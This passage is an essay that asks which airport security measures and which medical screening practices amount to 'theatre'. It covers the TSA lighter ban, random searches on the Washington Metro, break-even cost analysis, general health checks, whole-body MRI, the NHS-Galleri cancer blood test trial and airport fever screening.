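Some security measures target objects rather than people. In December 2004, Congress ordered the TSA to ban butane lighters from planes. Three years earlier, Richard Reid had used matches to try to light explosives in his shoes on a flight to Miami, and lawmakers worried that a lighter would have worked, according to CBS News' *TSA To Lift Ban On Most Lighters On Planes*. The TSA banned all lighters because screeners couldn't easily tell one kind from another, and it was soon collecting about 22,000 a day.

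The TSA let passengers carry ordinary lighters again in August 2007, after its head had described the ban as theatre. TSA (2007) presented the change as a way to concentrate on explosives. GAO's *Transportation Security Administration's Suspension of the Butane Lighter Ban Onboard Commercial Aircraft* (2008) covers the following year, when nobody used a lighter to set off a bomb on a plane, but disruptive passengers used lighters in seven reported incidents. Nine of the 12 industry representatives and experts GAO consulted supported the change, and they generally saw no difference between allowing lighters and allowing matches. One dissenter feared that a hijacker might start a fire as a diversion.

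The TSA claimed that screeners became better at finding bombs once they stopped looking for lighters. That may be true, but the agency introduced new training, drills and equipment at about the same time and could not separate their effects. Nobody used a lighter to set off a bomb in the year after the ban ended, but attacks were so rare that this is weak evidence that ending it was safe. The best argument against the ban is that an attacker could have brought matches instead.

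Reid's attempt also led to the rule that passengers take off their shoes, which the TSA made general in 2006 and DHS ended in July 2025. By then the TSA had long let travellers in PreCheck, its lighter screening scheme, keep their shoes on. For a time it also sent random passengers through the PreCheck lanes without assessing their risk, a practice that Roth criticised. An attacker therefore had some chance of being screened without taking off their shoes.

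Dropping the shoe rule doesn't prove that it was always useless, because better scanners can make a useful precaution redundant. The same applies to the limit on liquids, introduced after a 2006 plot to blow up transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives. The United States kept its limit of 3.4 ounces (100 millilitres) when it dropped the shoe rule, while some European airports with newer scanners accept bottles of up to two litres. Intelligence work, not a checkpoint, stopped the plot, which shows that the danger was real but not how much the limit reduces it.

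### Random searches on the Washington Metro

In December 2010 police began randomly searching passengers' bags on Washington's Metro. They used swabs and dogs to look for explosives, and anyone who refused could not take the bag into the station, according to METRO Magazine's *D.C. Metro will conduct random carry-on inspections* (2010). On the first day they inspected 25 bags in an hour at one station, according to The Daily Record's *Metro begins random searches of passengers’ bags* (2010).

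After 18 months, the Metro's police had made no arrests from the searches. The police chief replied, according to the local news site DCist, that security measures don't necessarily catch anybody and that the unpredictability of the searches protected an open system. He was right that the lack of arrests doesn't settle whether the searches worked. If a bomber tried to attack the Metro once every ten years on average, there would be about an 86% chance of no attempt in any 18-month period, so even perfect searches would probably have caught nobody.

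A bigger problem is that the searches cover so few people. If 500 people with bags entered a station every hour and police searched 25 of them, at two of the system's 86 stations at a time, a bomber who picked a station without checking for searches would have about a 1 in 860 chance of being searched. A bomber who saw the search table could use another entrance, and one whom the police selected could refuse and leave. The searches would therefore deter only attackers who greatly overestimated the risk, or who disliked uncertainty so much that a tiny chance put them off. Either is possible, but the police offered no evidence of it.

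### How many attacks would make a measure pay

Break-even analysis, Stewart and Mueller's way round the unknown probability of an attack, comes down to one formula:

*break-even attacks per year = annual cost ÷ (loss per attack × risk reduction)*

If a successful attack would cost $5 billion, a measure that costs $1 billion a year and reduces the risk by 10% saves an average of $500 million for each attack that would have succeeded without it. It therefore breaks even if there would otherwise be two successful attacks a year. A measure that costs $50 million a year and reduces the risk by 25% saves an average of $1.25 billion per attack, so it breaks even at one every 25 years.

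The pair applied similar reasoning in 2008 to air marshals and the cockpit doors that airlines reinforced after September 11. They assumed that without the new security, an attack on that scale would happen about once a decade, which would average 300 deaths a year. They credited the doors with about a sixth of the reduction in risk and the marshals, who are on few flights, with about a sixtieth.

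| | Reinforced doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Lives saved per year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

American regulators commonly accept costs of $1 million to $10 million per life saved, so the doors look like good value and the marshals very poor value. Mueller and Stewart assumed the shares of risk reduction rather than measuring them, but marshals would have to be about 18 times as effective as they assumed to bring the cost down to even $10 million per life saved.

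SPOT cost $878 million from 2007 to 2012 by Roth's figures, or about $146 million a year. If an attack would cost $5 billion and SPOT reduced the risk by 1%, the program would pay for itself only if there were almost three attacks a year. If it reduced the risk by 10%, one attack every three and a half years would be enough. GAO had recommended a cost-benefit analysis if research ever validated the method, but by August 2013 the TSA had none under way. In a 2017 review, GAO found that the agency had no tool for weighing costs against effectiveness across all its measures.

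Break-even analysis is less useful for measures that look cheap. Disposing of banned lighters cost the TSA $4.3 million in 2006. If that were the ban's whole cost for the year, it would pay for itself by preventing one $5 billion attack about every 1,160 years, a possibility that no record of incidents could rule out. The calculation leaves out the demand on screeners' attention, which was the agency head's concern.

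### Passengers who drove instead

Security measures also burden travellers and lead to some deaths. At the end of 2002, American airports had to start screening all checked bags for explosives. Airports introduced the screening at different times, which allowed Garrick Blalock and two colleagues at Cornell University to separate its effect from the general fear of flying after September 11. In 2007 they estimated that the screening had reduced passenger numbers by about 6%, costing airlines $1.1 billion in the last quarter of 2002.

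Some of the missing passengers drove, and driving is much more dangerous than flying. The Cornell researchers estimated that this caused 129 extra road deaths in that quarter. Their estimate depends on how many people the screening deterred from flying and on how many more die on the roads when fewer people fly. Multiplying it by four to get an annual toll, as some commentators have done, also assumes that travellers never got used to the screening and that airports never made it quicker.

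Screening checked bags can stop a bomb that would kill everyone on board, so a side effect doesn't make it theatre. But any calculation of how much safer it made people should include the road deaths. If it led to 129 of them in a quarter, it would have had to save more than that many lives from bombs over the same period to leave travellers safer overall. Passenger numbers also fell by 6%, so any travellers who flew because the screening reassured them were fewer than those whom the inconvenience kept away.

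### Which of these measures are theatre?

By the effect definition, the checkpoint as a whole is not theatre, because without it anyone could board with a rifle. The 96% miss rate applies only to objects that testers had hidden. Screeners who missed nearly everything in the covert tests would still stop an attacker who took no trouble to hide his weapon, and even a 4% chance of being caught may deter a few who would hide theirs. Leaks about the tests may have weakened that deterrence, since attackers could learn from them how good their chances were. Travellers who assume that screeners catch nearly everything greatly overestimate their protection.

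A single part of the checkpoint, such as the body scanners, could still be theatre. To find out, testers would have had to send the same objects through lanes with and without the scanners, and no such comparison appears in the public summaries.

Of these measures, the lighter ban comes closest to giving no real protection, because attackers had an obvious substitute. The case against SPOT is nearly as clear, because the TSA never showed that its officers could recognise a terrorist. The Metro searches gave very little protection unless they deterred attackers, and nobody knows whether they did. The shoe and liquids rules remain undecided cases, because each responded to a method that terrorists had tried to use.

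There is little evidence about whether any of these measures made people feel safer. The TSA claimed that lifting the lighter ban had made passengers less anxious, which would suggest that the ban had not reassured them, but GAO found that the agency had not analysed passengers' anxiety. Many travellers may never have noticed the SPOT officers. If they didn't, and the programme made nobody else feel safer, it wasted about $900 million without being security theatre.

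## What health theatre is

Persad (2016), in *Health Theater*, uses the term for screening and health care that provide "a mere simulacrum of protection against medical risk" instead of medical benefit. He argues that some medical practices resemble security theatre closely enough to deserve a matching name. Doctors who screen healthy patients, like airport staff who screen passengers, are looking for something most of those people don't have.

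Persad starts from Schneier's 2003 definition, so whether a practice is health theatre also depends on what it does. A doctor who believes in a useless test is still providing health theatre if her patients believe in it too. The term covers treatments as well as tests. Antibiotics do nothing against a cold, because viruses cause colds, but a patient may think they are protecting him from something worse.

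According to Persad, security theatre and health theatre often share the same faults. They cost a lot, use advanced technology in place of personal assessment, and ignore differences between individuals. They also make people more anxious in general and disregard the harm caused by false positives.

None of these faults is part of the definition. A brain scan after a serious head injury is expensive and high-tech, but it isn't theatre. Personal assessment doesn't guarantee protection. SPOT, the TSA's behaviour-detection programme, relied on officers' judgement of individual travellers, and nobody showed that it could identify terrorists.

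Persad grants that health theatre can make patients feel respected and give them psychological security. A patient sent for a scan knows that her doctor took her worry seriously, even if the scan can't help her.

One of the three alternatives he discusses is high-touch medicine, in which clinicians give patients more time and attention. In the AMA interview *Dr. Abraham Verghese looks at patient-physician relationship*, Verghese describes the physical examination as a ritual that seals the bond between patient and doctor. An examination might therefore make a patient feel respected without an expensive scan. But it can also be theatre, if a healthy patient thinks that having a doctor listen to his chest every year protects him from a heart attack.

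Another alternative is to test only patients with symptoms or a family history. Because a larger share of these patients are ill, testing them produces far fewer false alarms for each case found.

The remaining alternative is to remove threats at their source. Replacing lead water pipes, for example, protects children whether or not anyone tests their blood, and doesn't carry the risk of false positives that testing does.

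Persad also considers how the law could support these alternatives through changes to health care financing and liability, and more investment in public health. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, is an example of how financing can help. As the physician Michael Rothberg explains in *The $50 000 Physical*, Medicare traditionally refused to pay for routine physicals. It now covers a yearly "wellness visit", in which the only physical examination is a measurement of blood pressure and body mass index. The doctor spends the rest of the visit on the patient's history, risk factors, advice and evidence-based screening.

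A doctor may order a test because she fears a lawsuit if she leaves it out. One doctor remarked in KevinMD's *Despite the uselessness of the annual physical, we still have to do* (2006) that "Patients (and jurors) don't read medical journal articles advising against physicals". This single remark is evidence that some doctors have this fear, but it doesn't show how many tests the fear leads to.

### How medicine differs from security

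Medical tests can't deter disease. According to the Cato Institute article on SPOT, airport searches may deter terrorists, but colonoscopies don't "chase away" cancers. Even an empty rifle may deter an attacker, whereas a scan can't prevent cancer if nobody reads it. Bacteria do adapt to antibiotics by evolving resistance, but they can't be bluffed. Anyone who defends a medical test therefore has to show that it leads to better treatment or healthier behaviour.

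Displacement has a rough medical counterpart. A patient saved from one disease may soon die of another, or of the treatment. Researchers therefore count deaths from every cause as well as deaths from the disease they were looking for.

Trials of general health checks show little sign that clear results encourage people to carry on smoking. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of general health checks in adults* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of eight randomised trials found little or no effect on smoking or heavy drinking, so the checks didn't persuade many people to stop either.

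The patient is often the person at risk, the person being reassured and the person paying. An airport search can reassure a voter who never flies, but a medical test mostly reassures the person who takes it. Patients may keep paying for useless tests because a healthy person feels well both before and after one, and so can't tell that it doesn't work. Insurers and employers also pay for many tests, and an infectious disease puts other people at risk too.

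Comfort is one of the aims of medicine, so a measure that only reassures is harder to dismiss. David Liss, who studies health checks, told Northwestern University (2021) that the feelings people take away from a visit matter to their health and wellbeing over time. But if relief from worry counted as protection, any useless test that calmed people would qualify, and almost nothing would be health theatre. It is clearer to judge a test for heart disease by whether it reduces heart disease, and to count comfort as a separate benefit.

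An unnecessary test can also injure the patient directly. Rothberg's father went for a routine physical, and one test led to another. His doctors grew more anxious with each one, in what Rothberg calls an unstoppable cascade that almost killed his father. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a test can do more harm than good. Airport screening can also lead to deaths, as it may have done when it led travellers to drive instead of fly, but a bag search doesn't physically injure the traveller.

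### Do general health checks save lives?

A general health check looks for several diseases or risk factors in someone who doesn't feel ill. The American version is the annual physical. In a poll cited by KFF Health News' *Ritual, Not Science, Keeps The Annual Physical Alive*, 62% of people said they had one every year. Experts have advised against it for decades. In 1979, a Canadian government task force recommended giving up the standard annual physical, according to Rosenthal (2012).

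Cochrane's 2019 review *General health checks for reducing illness and mortality* covers 17 trials in which researchers invited some adults to health checks and not others. Fifteen of the trials, with 251,891 participants, reported results. The risk ratios below divide the risk in the invited group by the risk in the other group, so a ratio of 1.00 means the invitations made no difference.

| Outcome | Trials | Participants | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
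|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 11 | 233,298 | 1.00 (0.97 to 1.03) | High |
| Death from cancer | 8 | 139,290 | 1.01 (0.92 to 1.12) | High |
| Death from cardiovascular disease | 9 | 170,227 | 1.05 (0.94 to 1.16) | Moderate |
| Heart disease, fatal or not | 4 | 164,881 | 0.98 (0.94 to 1.03) | High |
| Stroke, fatal or not | 3 | 107,421 | 1.05 (0.95 to 1.17) | Moderate |

The result for deaths from any cause is unusually precise because 21,535 participants died, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. About 9% of participants died during the trials, so a 3% reduction, the largest the interval allows, would mean about one death avoided for every 360 people invited. Many people would consider that worthwhile. But the interval also allows about one extra death for every 360, and the best estimate is no difference.

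The trials also measured the effect of being invited to a check, and some of the people invited didn't go. If 60% had attended, and the checks had cut their risk of death by 5%, the whole invited group would have shown a reduction of only about 3%. The results are therefore compatible with a modest benefit to those who attend, but not a large one.

Cochrane suggests two reasons why the checks achieved so little. Family doctors may already spot high-risk patients who come in about something else, and the people at highest risk may ignore the invitation or the advice that follows. If the first explanation is right, a health check largely duplicates what family doctors already do, and it might do far more good where people rarely see a doctor.

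Wang and colleagues' newer review includes 22 randomised trials and 34 other studies. Of the 13 trials that reported deaths from any cause, ten found no significant reduction. None of the four that reported cardiovascular events found a significant reduction either. People who choose to attend health checks do live longer. In a study of 625,279 older people in China, those who had regular checks had a death rate 56% lower than those who didn't. Hardly any medical treatment has so large an effect, so a likelier explanation is that people who go for checks tend to be healthier, richer and more careful to begin with, and that some of the others were too ill to go.

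Some trials in older or high-risk people did find fewer deaths. In the American Senior Health Watch trial of 4,195 older people, 8% of those offered preventive visits had died after two years, compared with 11% of those given usual care. After six years the figures were 19% and 22%. These results support Persad's case for targeting, since people at high risk have more to gain from the same improvement in blood pressure.

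Other trials found signs of harm. A Danish trial with 17,845 participants invited some of them to up to three checks, and over 30 years the invited group had a stroke rate 14% higher than the rest. The researchers suggested that overdiagnosis, overtreatment or psychological strain might be the cause. In an American trial, more participants aged 75 or over died in the group offered preventive services, but a later analysis attributed this mainly to their greater use of advance directives, in which people can refuse life-prolonging treatment. With this many trials, outcomes and age groups, chance alone will produce a few striking results in both directions, which is a reason to be cautious about the benefits in older people too.

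The checks clearly find and treat more disease. In a British study of 138,788 people, those who attended were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be diagnosed with high blood pressure and 1.4 points more likely to be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. Trials also found modest improvements in blood pressure and cholesterol. This didn't lead to fewer deaths. The improvements may have been too small to matter much in people at low risk, and some of the diagnoses may have been overdiagnosis.

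Many of the trials are also old. In *General Health Checks in Adults for Reducing Disease-Related Morbidity and Mortality*, Corey Fogleman, an editor at the journal American Family Physician, objects that they predate most modern advice on cancer screening, cholesterol and depression, and that most took place outside the United States and Canada. He is right that a check today could offer better treatment than one in the 1970s. But ordinary care has improved too, so only new trials could show whether the gap between people who have checks and people who don't has widened.

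### Trust and proven tests

Many defenders of the annual physical accept the evidence about deaths but value the visit for other reasons. The physician Allan Goroll argues that people want a close and trusting relationship with their own doctor. Medical Xpress' *Pros and cons of annual physical discussed* (2015) reports his claim that patients with such a relationship function better, are more satisfied and are more likely to take their medicine.

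If trust prevented many deaths, the trials should have shown it, because they counted deaths regardless of how the checks might have prevented them. Goroll could reasonably answer that many of the trials didn't test what he is defending. Nurses carried out the checks in one large British trial, and several trials offered only a single visit. Those trials are weak evidence about the effect of seeing the same doctor every year for a decade.

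The more time doctors spend with healthy patients, the less they have for ill ones. Ateev Mehrotra, a professor of health policy at Harvard, points out in AJMC's *Arguing for and against the annual physical* that annual physicals account for about 10% of visits to primary care doctors and may be crowding out more urgent problems. If so, they also harm patients who never had the check and who go to emergency departments because they can't get an appointment.

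Another defence is that the visit lets doctors offer tests that do work. In a Canadian study of 2,332 women, those who had regular examinations were much more likely to have had a smear test for cervical cancer or a mammogram. Some of the difference must be because women who go for regular examinations are also more likely to go for screening. For this defence to hold, the visit must lead to tests that patients wouldn't otherwise have had. If a reminder letter would bring in as many people for smear tests, the rest of the visit does nothing more to protect them against cervical cancer.

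The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mehrotra thinks people should see a doctor when something is wrong or an important preventive test is due. Liss and Linder (2021), in *The subtle virtues of routine doctors visits*, think most adults can skip the annual physical and routine laboratory tests, but that everyone should have an occasional check-up to catch up on preventive care and keep in touch with a doctor. They disagree with Mehrotra mainly about whether healthy people need an appointment for those two things.

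Whether a general health check is theatre depends on what it is supposed to prevent. An annual physical does little or nothing to postpone death for an average adult with a decent family doctor, so it is health theatre if he has it to live longer. It isn't theatre for a woman if it leads her to have an overdue smear test.

The trials also cast some doubt on Persad's claim that health theatre makes people more anxious. Wang and colleagues found that the psychological effects of checks were mostly neutral or slightly good. In one Danish trial, anxiety and depression eased for a while afterwards. The participants knew whether they'd had a check, so their answers are weaker evidence than a count of deaths. But a very large study in Taiwan found a modestly higher risk of suicide among people over 65 who had been screened, concentrated soon after the check. Persad may still be right about anxiety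 across society, since a trial that compares two groups can't measure worry that advertisements and news reports have spread to both.

### Executive physicals

Some employers buy their senior staff a longer, more luxurious check-up called an executive physical. Pirate Wires' *The Executive Physical* reports that leading American hospitals see thousands of these patients a year, and that companies can deduct the cost while employees pay no tax on the benefit. Rosenthal compares the search for hidden disease in these physicals to Homeland Security officers' zealous search for terrorists.

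The physician Brian Rank has called executive physicals ineffective, expensive and unfair. Johnson, in *Let's Get Physical*, agrees and compares them to a spa visit. She especially objects to clinics that sell whole-body scans without mentioning that the scans are unproven.

Adding tests to a check-up makes a false alarm more likely without necessarily making the check-up more protective. Laboratories commonly set the normal range for a blood test so that 95% of healthy people fall within it. If a healthy executive takes 20 such tests with independent results, the chance that at least one will be abnormal is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real test results are often related, which lowers the figure somewhat. Even so, a thorough battery of tests will give many healthy people an abnormal result to worry about, and their own doctors have to deal with it. One American physician complains in Sensible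 Medicine that two or three times a month he receives a report from a patient's executive physical, the latest eight pages long.

The patient's company pays for an executive physical, and the physician in Sensible Medicine writes that the benefit is meant to make employees feel valued. It may well do that, but people who can't get one may conclude that they are missing out. A contributor to the New England Journal of Medicine's blogs warns that executive physicals strengthen the belief that heart screening must be good for people and that only a lack of money keeps them from getting it. The contributor sees no evidence for such screening beyond tests for high blood pressure, abnormal blood fats and diabetes.

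### Telling useful screening from theatre

The World Health Organization published a widely used set of criteria for screening in 1968. They come from Wilson and Jungner (1968), in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, and in shortened form they are:

1. The disease is an important health problem.
2. There is an accepted treatment for it.
3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.
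4. The disease has a recognisable latent or early stage.
5. There is a suitable test.
6. The population finds the test acceptable.
7. Doctors understand how the disease develops.
8. There is an agreed policy on whom to treat.
9. The cost of finding cases is in proportion to medical spending as a whole.
10. Screening is a continuing process, not a single campaign.

Screening newborns for phenylketonuria meets these criteria well. Babies with this inherited disorder can't break down part of the protein in their food, and without treatment this damages their brains. A special diet prevents most of the damage if it starts early enough. *The History of and Advances in Newborn Screening* dates the screening to the early 1960s, when Robert Guthrie developed a test that needs only a few spots of dried blood on filter paper. The disorder is so rare that false positives can easily outnumber true ones,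 but this is acceptable because a second blood test is cheap and a missed case can lead to brain damage.

Prostate cancer is a harder case. The disease is clearly important, with about 180,000 diagnoses and 29,000 deaths a year in the United States according to Cato's article, and there is a simple blood test for it. But many of these men are overdiagnosed, and doctors can't always tell which ones. Treatment can leave a man incontinent or impotent. The difficulty is with the seventh and eighth criteria, since doctors don't know well enough how a given cancer will develop or whom to treat. These problems don't make the screening theatre, since it may still save some lives, but a man who has the test may be worse off for it.

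The criteria apply to one disease at a time, so each part of a general health check has to be justified separately. Measuring blood pressure is well justified, since the test is cheap and harmless and treatment works. A scan that might find anything is hard to justify, because there can be no agreed policy on whom to treat for a finding that nobody was looking for.

A measure can fail one of the criteria without being theatre. An excellent test that costs too much fails the ninth, but it would still protect the people who took it. A one-time campaign that finds and cures a thousand cases of tuberculosis fails the tenth. *The History of and Advances in Newborn Screening* therefore treats the ten principles as considerations to work through, not as strict criteria.

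A test might also meet all ten criteria and still be theatre. If a disease has an early stage, a reliable test and an accepted treatment, but the treatment works just as well once symptoms appear, screening would find many cases early without improving outcomes. The original list requires an accepted treatment, but not evidence that starting it sooner helps. Later versions address this. The criteria on HealthKnowledge, a British training resource for public health, include whether early intervention improves outcomes. Malaysia's College of Paediatrics, in *The Current Perspective, Ethical Considerations, and a Position Statement on Expanded Newborn Screening*, requires that waiting for symptoms could not achieve comparable results. Phenylketonuria meets that requirement because much of the damage is permanent by the time a child has symptoms.

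## Body scans, cancer blood tests, fever checks and surface cleaning

"There is no evidence that it works" can mean that a benefit is unproven, because nobody has run a study able to detect it, or disproven, because researchers have run such a study and found nothing. The trials of general health checks were large enough to rule out a big reduction in deaths but not a very small one. Critics who call a measure theatre have often shown only that its benefit is unproven.

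### Whole-body MRI

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses magnets and radio waves to make pictures of the organs. Companies such as Prenuvo, which charges about $2,500, sell whole-body MRI scans to people with no symptoms. The sellers point out that routine screening covers only a few cancers and that many others cause no symptoms until they have spread. MRI also doesn't expose people to ionizing radiation, as a CT scan does.

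In a 2019 review of 12 studies covering 5,373 people without symptoms, Robert and Thomas Kwee estimated that the scans produced a critical or unclear finding in about 32% of people and a critical finding in about 13%. Far fewer have cancer. In a study of about 1,000 people that Prenuvo presented in 2025, roughly 4% had a biopsy after the scan and 2% turned out to have cancer.

If both sets of figures held for the same 1,000 people, about 320 would get a worrying or unclear result, 40 would have a biopsy and 20 would learn that they had cancer. This is only a rough estimate, because the studies scanned different people using different methods.

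Finding cancer in half of all biopsies is a respectable rate, and some of those 20 people may owe their lives to the scan. But everyone in Prenuvo's study was scanned, so it can't show how many would have done just as well without it. The Kwees' review doesn't help much either, because its estimate of the share of false positives was 16%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 66%, and none of the studies followed people with clear scans for more than five years to see whether they stayed well.

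The American College of Radiology, the main professional organisation for American radiologists, said in 2023 that there wasn't enough evidence to recommend body scans for people without symptoms, risk factors or a relevant family history. It knew of no evidence that the scans prolong life, and it expected them to produce many vague findings that lead to unnecessary tests and expense. Its scepticism is more persuasive because radiologists would earn money from more scans.

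How much harm a false alarm does depends on what doctors do next. In *Over-Screening, Rigid Protocols, and Changing Guidelines*, Klugman describes an abnormal result from a routine recording of his heartbeat on a visibly malfunctioning machine. He asked for a second reading on another machine, but his doctor called an ambulance, which drove him about 1,000 feet to the hospital next door. The ambulance crew's reading looked normal, but he still spent seven hours at the hospital, at a total cost of $9,000. A repeat test would probably have settled the matter in minutes. An unclear shadow on a kidney in a body scan is usually harder to settle, since it may require another scan months later or a needle biopsy.

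Whole-body MRI is better justified for people at high risk of cancer. Doctors recommend a yearly scan for people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, a rare inherited condition that makes cancer very likely at a young age. For everyone else, the benefit is unproven. That isn't enough to call the scan theatre, but a customer who takes a clear result as proof that he is healthy is paying partly for reassurance.

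### The NHS-Galleri trial

Multi-cancer blood tests have much better evidence, because researchers have tested one in a very large randomised trial. The Galleri test, made by the American company GRAIL, looks for fragments of DNA that tumours shed into the blood. Tumour DNA carries different chemical marks from healthy DNA, and their pattern also suggests which organ the cancer is in. The test costs $949, according to WVIA's *FDA advisory panel recommends a first* (2026).

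England's National Health Service (NHS) and GRAIL began the trial in August 2021 and took the last blood samples in July 2024, according to *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial*. Researchers randomly divided 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 into two equal groups. One group had the test every year for three years in addition to usual care, and the other had usual care only. GRAIL paid for the study, and an independent academic group conducted it (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Grail multicancer early detection test*).

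The main question was whether the test would reduce the number of cancers found late, at stage 3 or 4, among 12 types that often grow quickly. Stage 4 means the cancer has spread to another part of the body. The researchers hoped for 20% fewer late-stage cancers. GRAIL (2026) published the results below. A ratio under 1.00 means fewer cancers in the tested group, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

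| | Stages 3 and 4 together | Stage 4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trial | 1.03 (0.92 to 1.14) | 0.86 (0.744 to 0.998) |
| First round | 1.19 (0.98 to 1.43) | 0.91 (0.71 to 1.18) |
| Second round | 0.95 (0.77 to 1.17) | 0.78 (0.57 to 1.06) |
| Third round | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.07) | 0.74 (0.57 to 0.95) |

The trial therefore failed on its main question. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*, the main paper, reports no significant reduction in late-stage diagnoses after three rounds and at least a year of further follow-up. The result does rule out a 20% reduction over this period, because that would be a ratio of 0.80, which is well outside the interval for the whole trial.

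The 14% fall in stage 4 cancers is more encouraging. GRAIL calls it "nominally statistically significant", while Levin-Scherz writes that it did not reach significance. Both are describing the same result, whose confidence interval ends just below 1.00. "Nominally" means that the result would pass the usual test if it were the only outcome tested. But researchers who test several outcomes will sometimes get such a result by luck, and here the most important outcome had already come out negative.

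GRAIL argues that the first round is misleading because a population's first screening picks up cancers that have been growing unnoticed for years, many of them already at stage 3. The untested group has such cancers too, but they haven't been diagnosed yet, and GRAIL expects them to surface with longer follow-up. NHS-Galleri's *Did the test help find cancer early?* explains the first round similarly. The trial's researchers will repeat the analysis with 12 more months of data.

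That may well be right, but it doesn't justify dropping the first round. If the test finds a late-stage cancer in the first round that would otherwise have caused symptoms in the second, the second round's count falls by one, even though nobody has avoided a late-stage cancer. The later rounds look better partly because some of their cases had already been found in the first. Even so, GRAIL (2026) told investors in November that the trial had shown a reduction of more than 20% in stage 4 diagnoses, which is true only of the second and third rounds.

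### Why finding more cancers may not save lives

Doctors diagnosed 3,637 cancers in the group given the Galleri blood test and 3,400 in the other group, according to The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint*. Screening of any kind found 1,173 of the cancers in the tested group and 290 in the other. Finding about four times as many cancers by screening might not save lives.

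One is lead time, the interval by which a test brings the diagnosis forward. For example, a man might have a cancer that would cause symptoms at 70 and kill him at 73. If a test finds it at 67 and treatment makes no difference, he still dies at 73, but he survives six years after his diagnosis instead of three. He now counts as a survivor in five-year survival statistics, although the test only let him know about his cancer three years earlier.

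Overdiagnosis can also raise the survival rate without saving lives. Suppose that 1,000 people are diagnosed with cancer and 400 are alive five years later, a survival rate of 40%. A new test then finds 500 more people with cancers that would never have caused trouble. All 500 survive, so the rate rises to 900 in 1,500, or 60%, even though the same 600 people have died.

Some of the 237 extra cancers in the tested group may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm, and others may have been found earlier than they would have been without the test. Following both groups for longer should help to distinguish the two. If the untested group's total catches up, the difference was mostly due to earlier diagnosis, but if it never does, some of the extra cancers were probably overdiagnosed.

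A shift from stage 4 to stage 3 raises the same problem. GRAIL points out that 64.2% of English patients with stage 3 bowel cancer survive five years, compared with 11.0% at stage 4. But a patient whose cancer the test catches at stage 3 may not do as well as the average stage 3 patient. The tumour may be faster-growing, or may already have spread in amounts too small for a scan to show.

In an earlier British trial of ovarian cancer screening with more than 200,000 women, Usha Menon and colleagues reported in 2021 that yearly blood tests led to 47% more cancers being found at stage 1 and about 25% fewer at stage 4, but deaths from the disease did not fall. The fall in stage 4 disease was bigger than Galleri achieved over its whole trial. However, the British trial covered only ovarian cancer, which is hard to treat, and a similar shift might do more good in bowel cancer.

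Only a count of deaths can show whether a cancer blood test saves lives, and Levin-Scherz notes that the NHS-Galleri trial was too small for that. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* calls the use of cancer stage as the main outcome unprecedented in such a trial and questions how policymakers should use the results.

### What a Galleri result tells the patient

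A positive result is worth taking seriously. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* reports that 937 of the 1,801 positive results over the three rounds (52%) led to a diagnosis of cancer, which is a high predictive value for a test of healthy people. Gibbs (2026) reports in *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial* that fewer than 0.5% of people without cancer got a false alarm.

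A negative result, reported as "no cancer signal detected", should reassure people much less than it appears to. In the first round, the test flagged 419 people who had cancer and missed 708. A negative result lowered a participant's chance of having a cancer that doctors would find in that round from about 1.6% to about 1.0%. In the third round, the test caught only 27% of cancers, and a negative result lowered the chance from about 1.5% to 1.1%.

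Phil Castle, who directs cancer prevention at America's National Cancer Institute, warned of this false sense of security in September 2026, when a panel of outside experts met to advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve the test. WVIA reports that the panel recommended approval anyway. It also advised that GRAIL should avoid the word "early" in its marketing and tell people to keep up their other cancer screening. GRAIL says the test should add to mammograms and colonoscopies, not replace them. If even a few customers skip a colonoscopy because of a clear blood test, the protection they lose must be subtracted from any benefit the blood test brings.

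The New England Journal of Medicine published the main results with an editorial on whether the test is ready for population-wide screening. The editorial's answer, quoted by Levin-Scherz, is "an unambiguous 'no'". The editorial and the panel don't directly contradict each other, since a regulator can let people buy a test that no health service should yet offer to everyone.

The headline of NDTV's *New Blood Test Claims To Detect Over 50 Cancers Before Symptoms* confuses unproven with disproven. It states that the test, Galleri, "does not" lower the risk of dying from cancer. The article, by a doctor who chairs the American Cancer Society's group on screening guidelines, explains that nobody has yet shown the test to lower that risk, which is correct on the present evidence. Galleri finds real cancers, possibly soon enough to help, so it would be premature to call the test theatre, though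 the label would fit an advertisement that promised customers they were safe.

The same kind of test could be more useful in people who already feel unwell. In November 2026 Britain's Department of Health and Social Care announced a trial of other blood tests in more than 20,000 patients aged 45 and over who see their doctor about abdominal symptoms (*New NHS blood test trial to help spot cancers earlier*, 2026). Cancer is more common in these patients, so a larger share of positive results should be correct, and they need investigation anyway. At present only 2% to 6% of urgent referrals for suspected cancer lead to a diagnosis.

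### Fever checks at airports

Airports in several countries have used heat-sensing cameras or thermometers to stop infected travellers during outbreaks. These checks can catch an infected traveller only if she has a fever at the time and the device detects it. They miss people who are still incubating the disease, never get a fever or have taken paracetamol to bring it down.

*Fever Screening at Airports* (Schneier, 2008) quotes an essay on a study of a fever-screening device. Only 10% to 16% of the people the device flagged had a fever, while 97% to 99% of those it passed had none. The essay concludes that the device misses few people with fevers, but the second figure doesn't show that it misses only a small proportion of them. If 2% of travellers have a fever, a broken device that passes everybody will be right 98% of the time and still miss every fever. As one of Schneier's readers objected,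 the study also tested only one instrument, which seemed to misread temperatures, so its results don't show that every thermometer is unreliable.

Even an accurate thermometer detects only fever, and most fevers have some other cause. Early in an outbreak, nearly all the alarms are therefore false. Suppose that ten of a million arriving passengers carry the new virus and five of them have a fever. A scanner that flags four of the five, along with 1% of everyone else, raises about 10,000 alarms, and only one in 2,500 is correct. If the outbreak grows until one passenger in 100 is infected, nearly 30% of the alarms are correct, but the scanner still misses six in ten infected passengers, or 6,000 per million arrivals.

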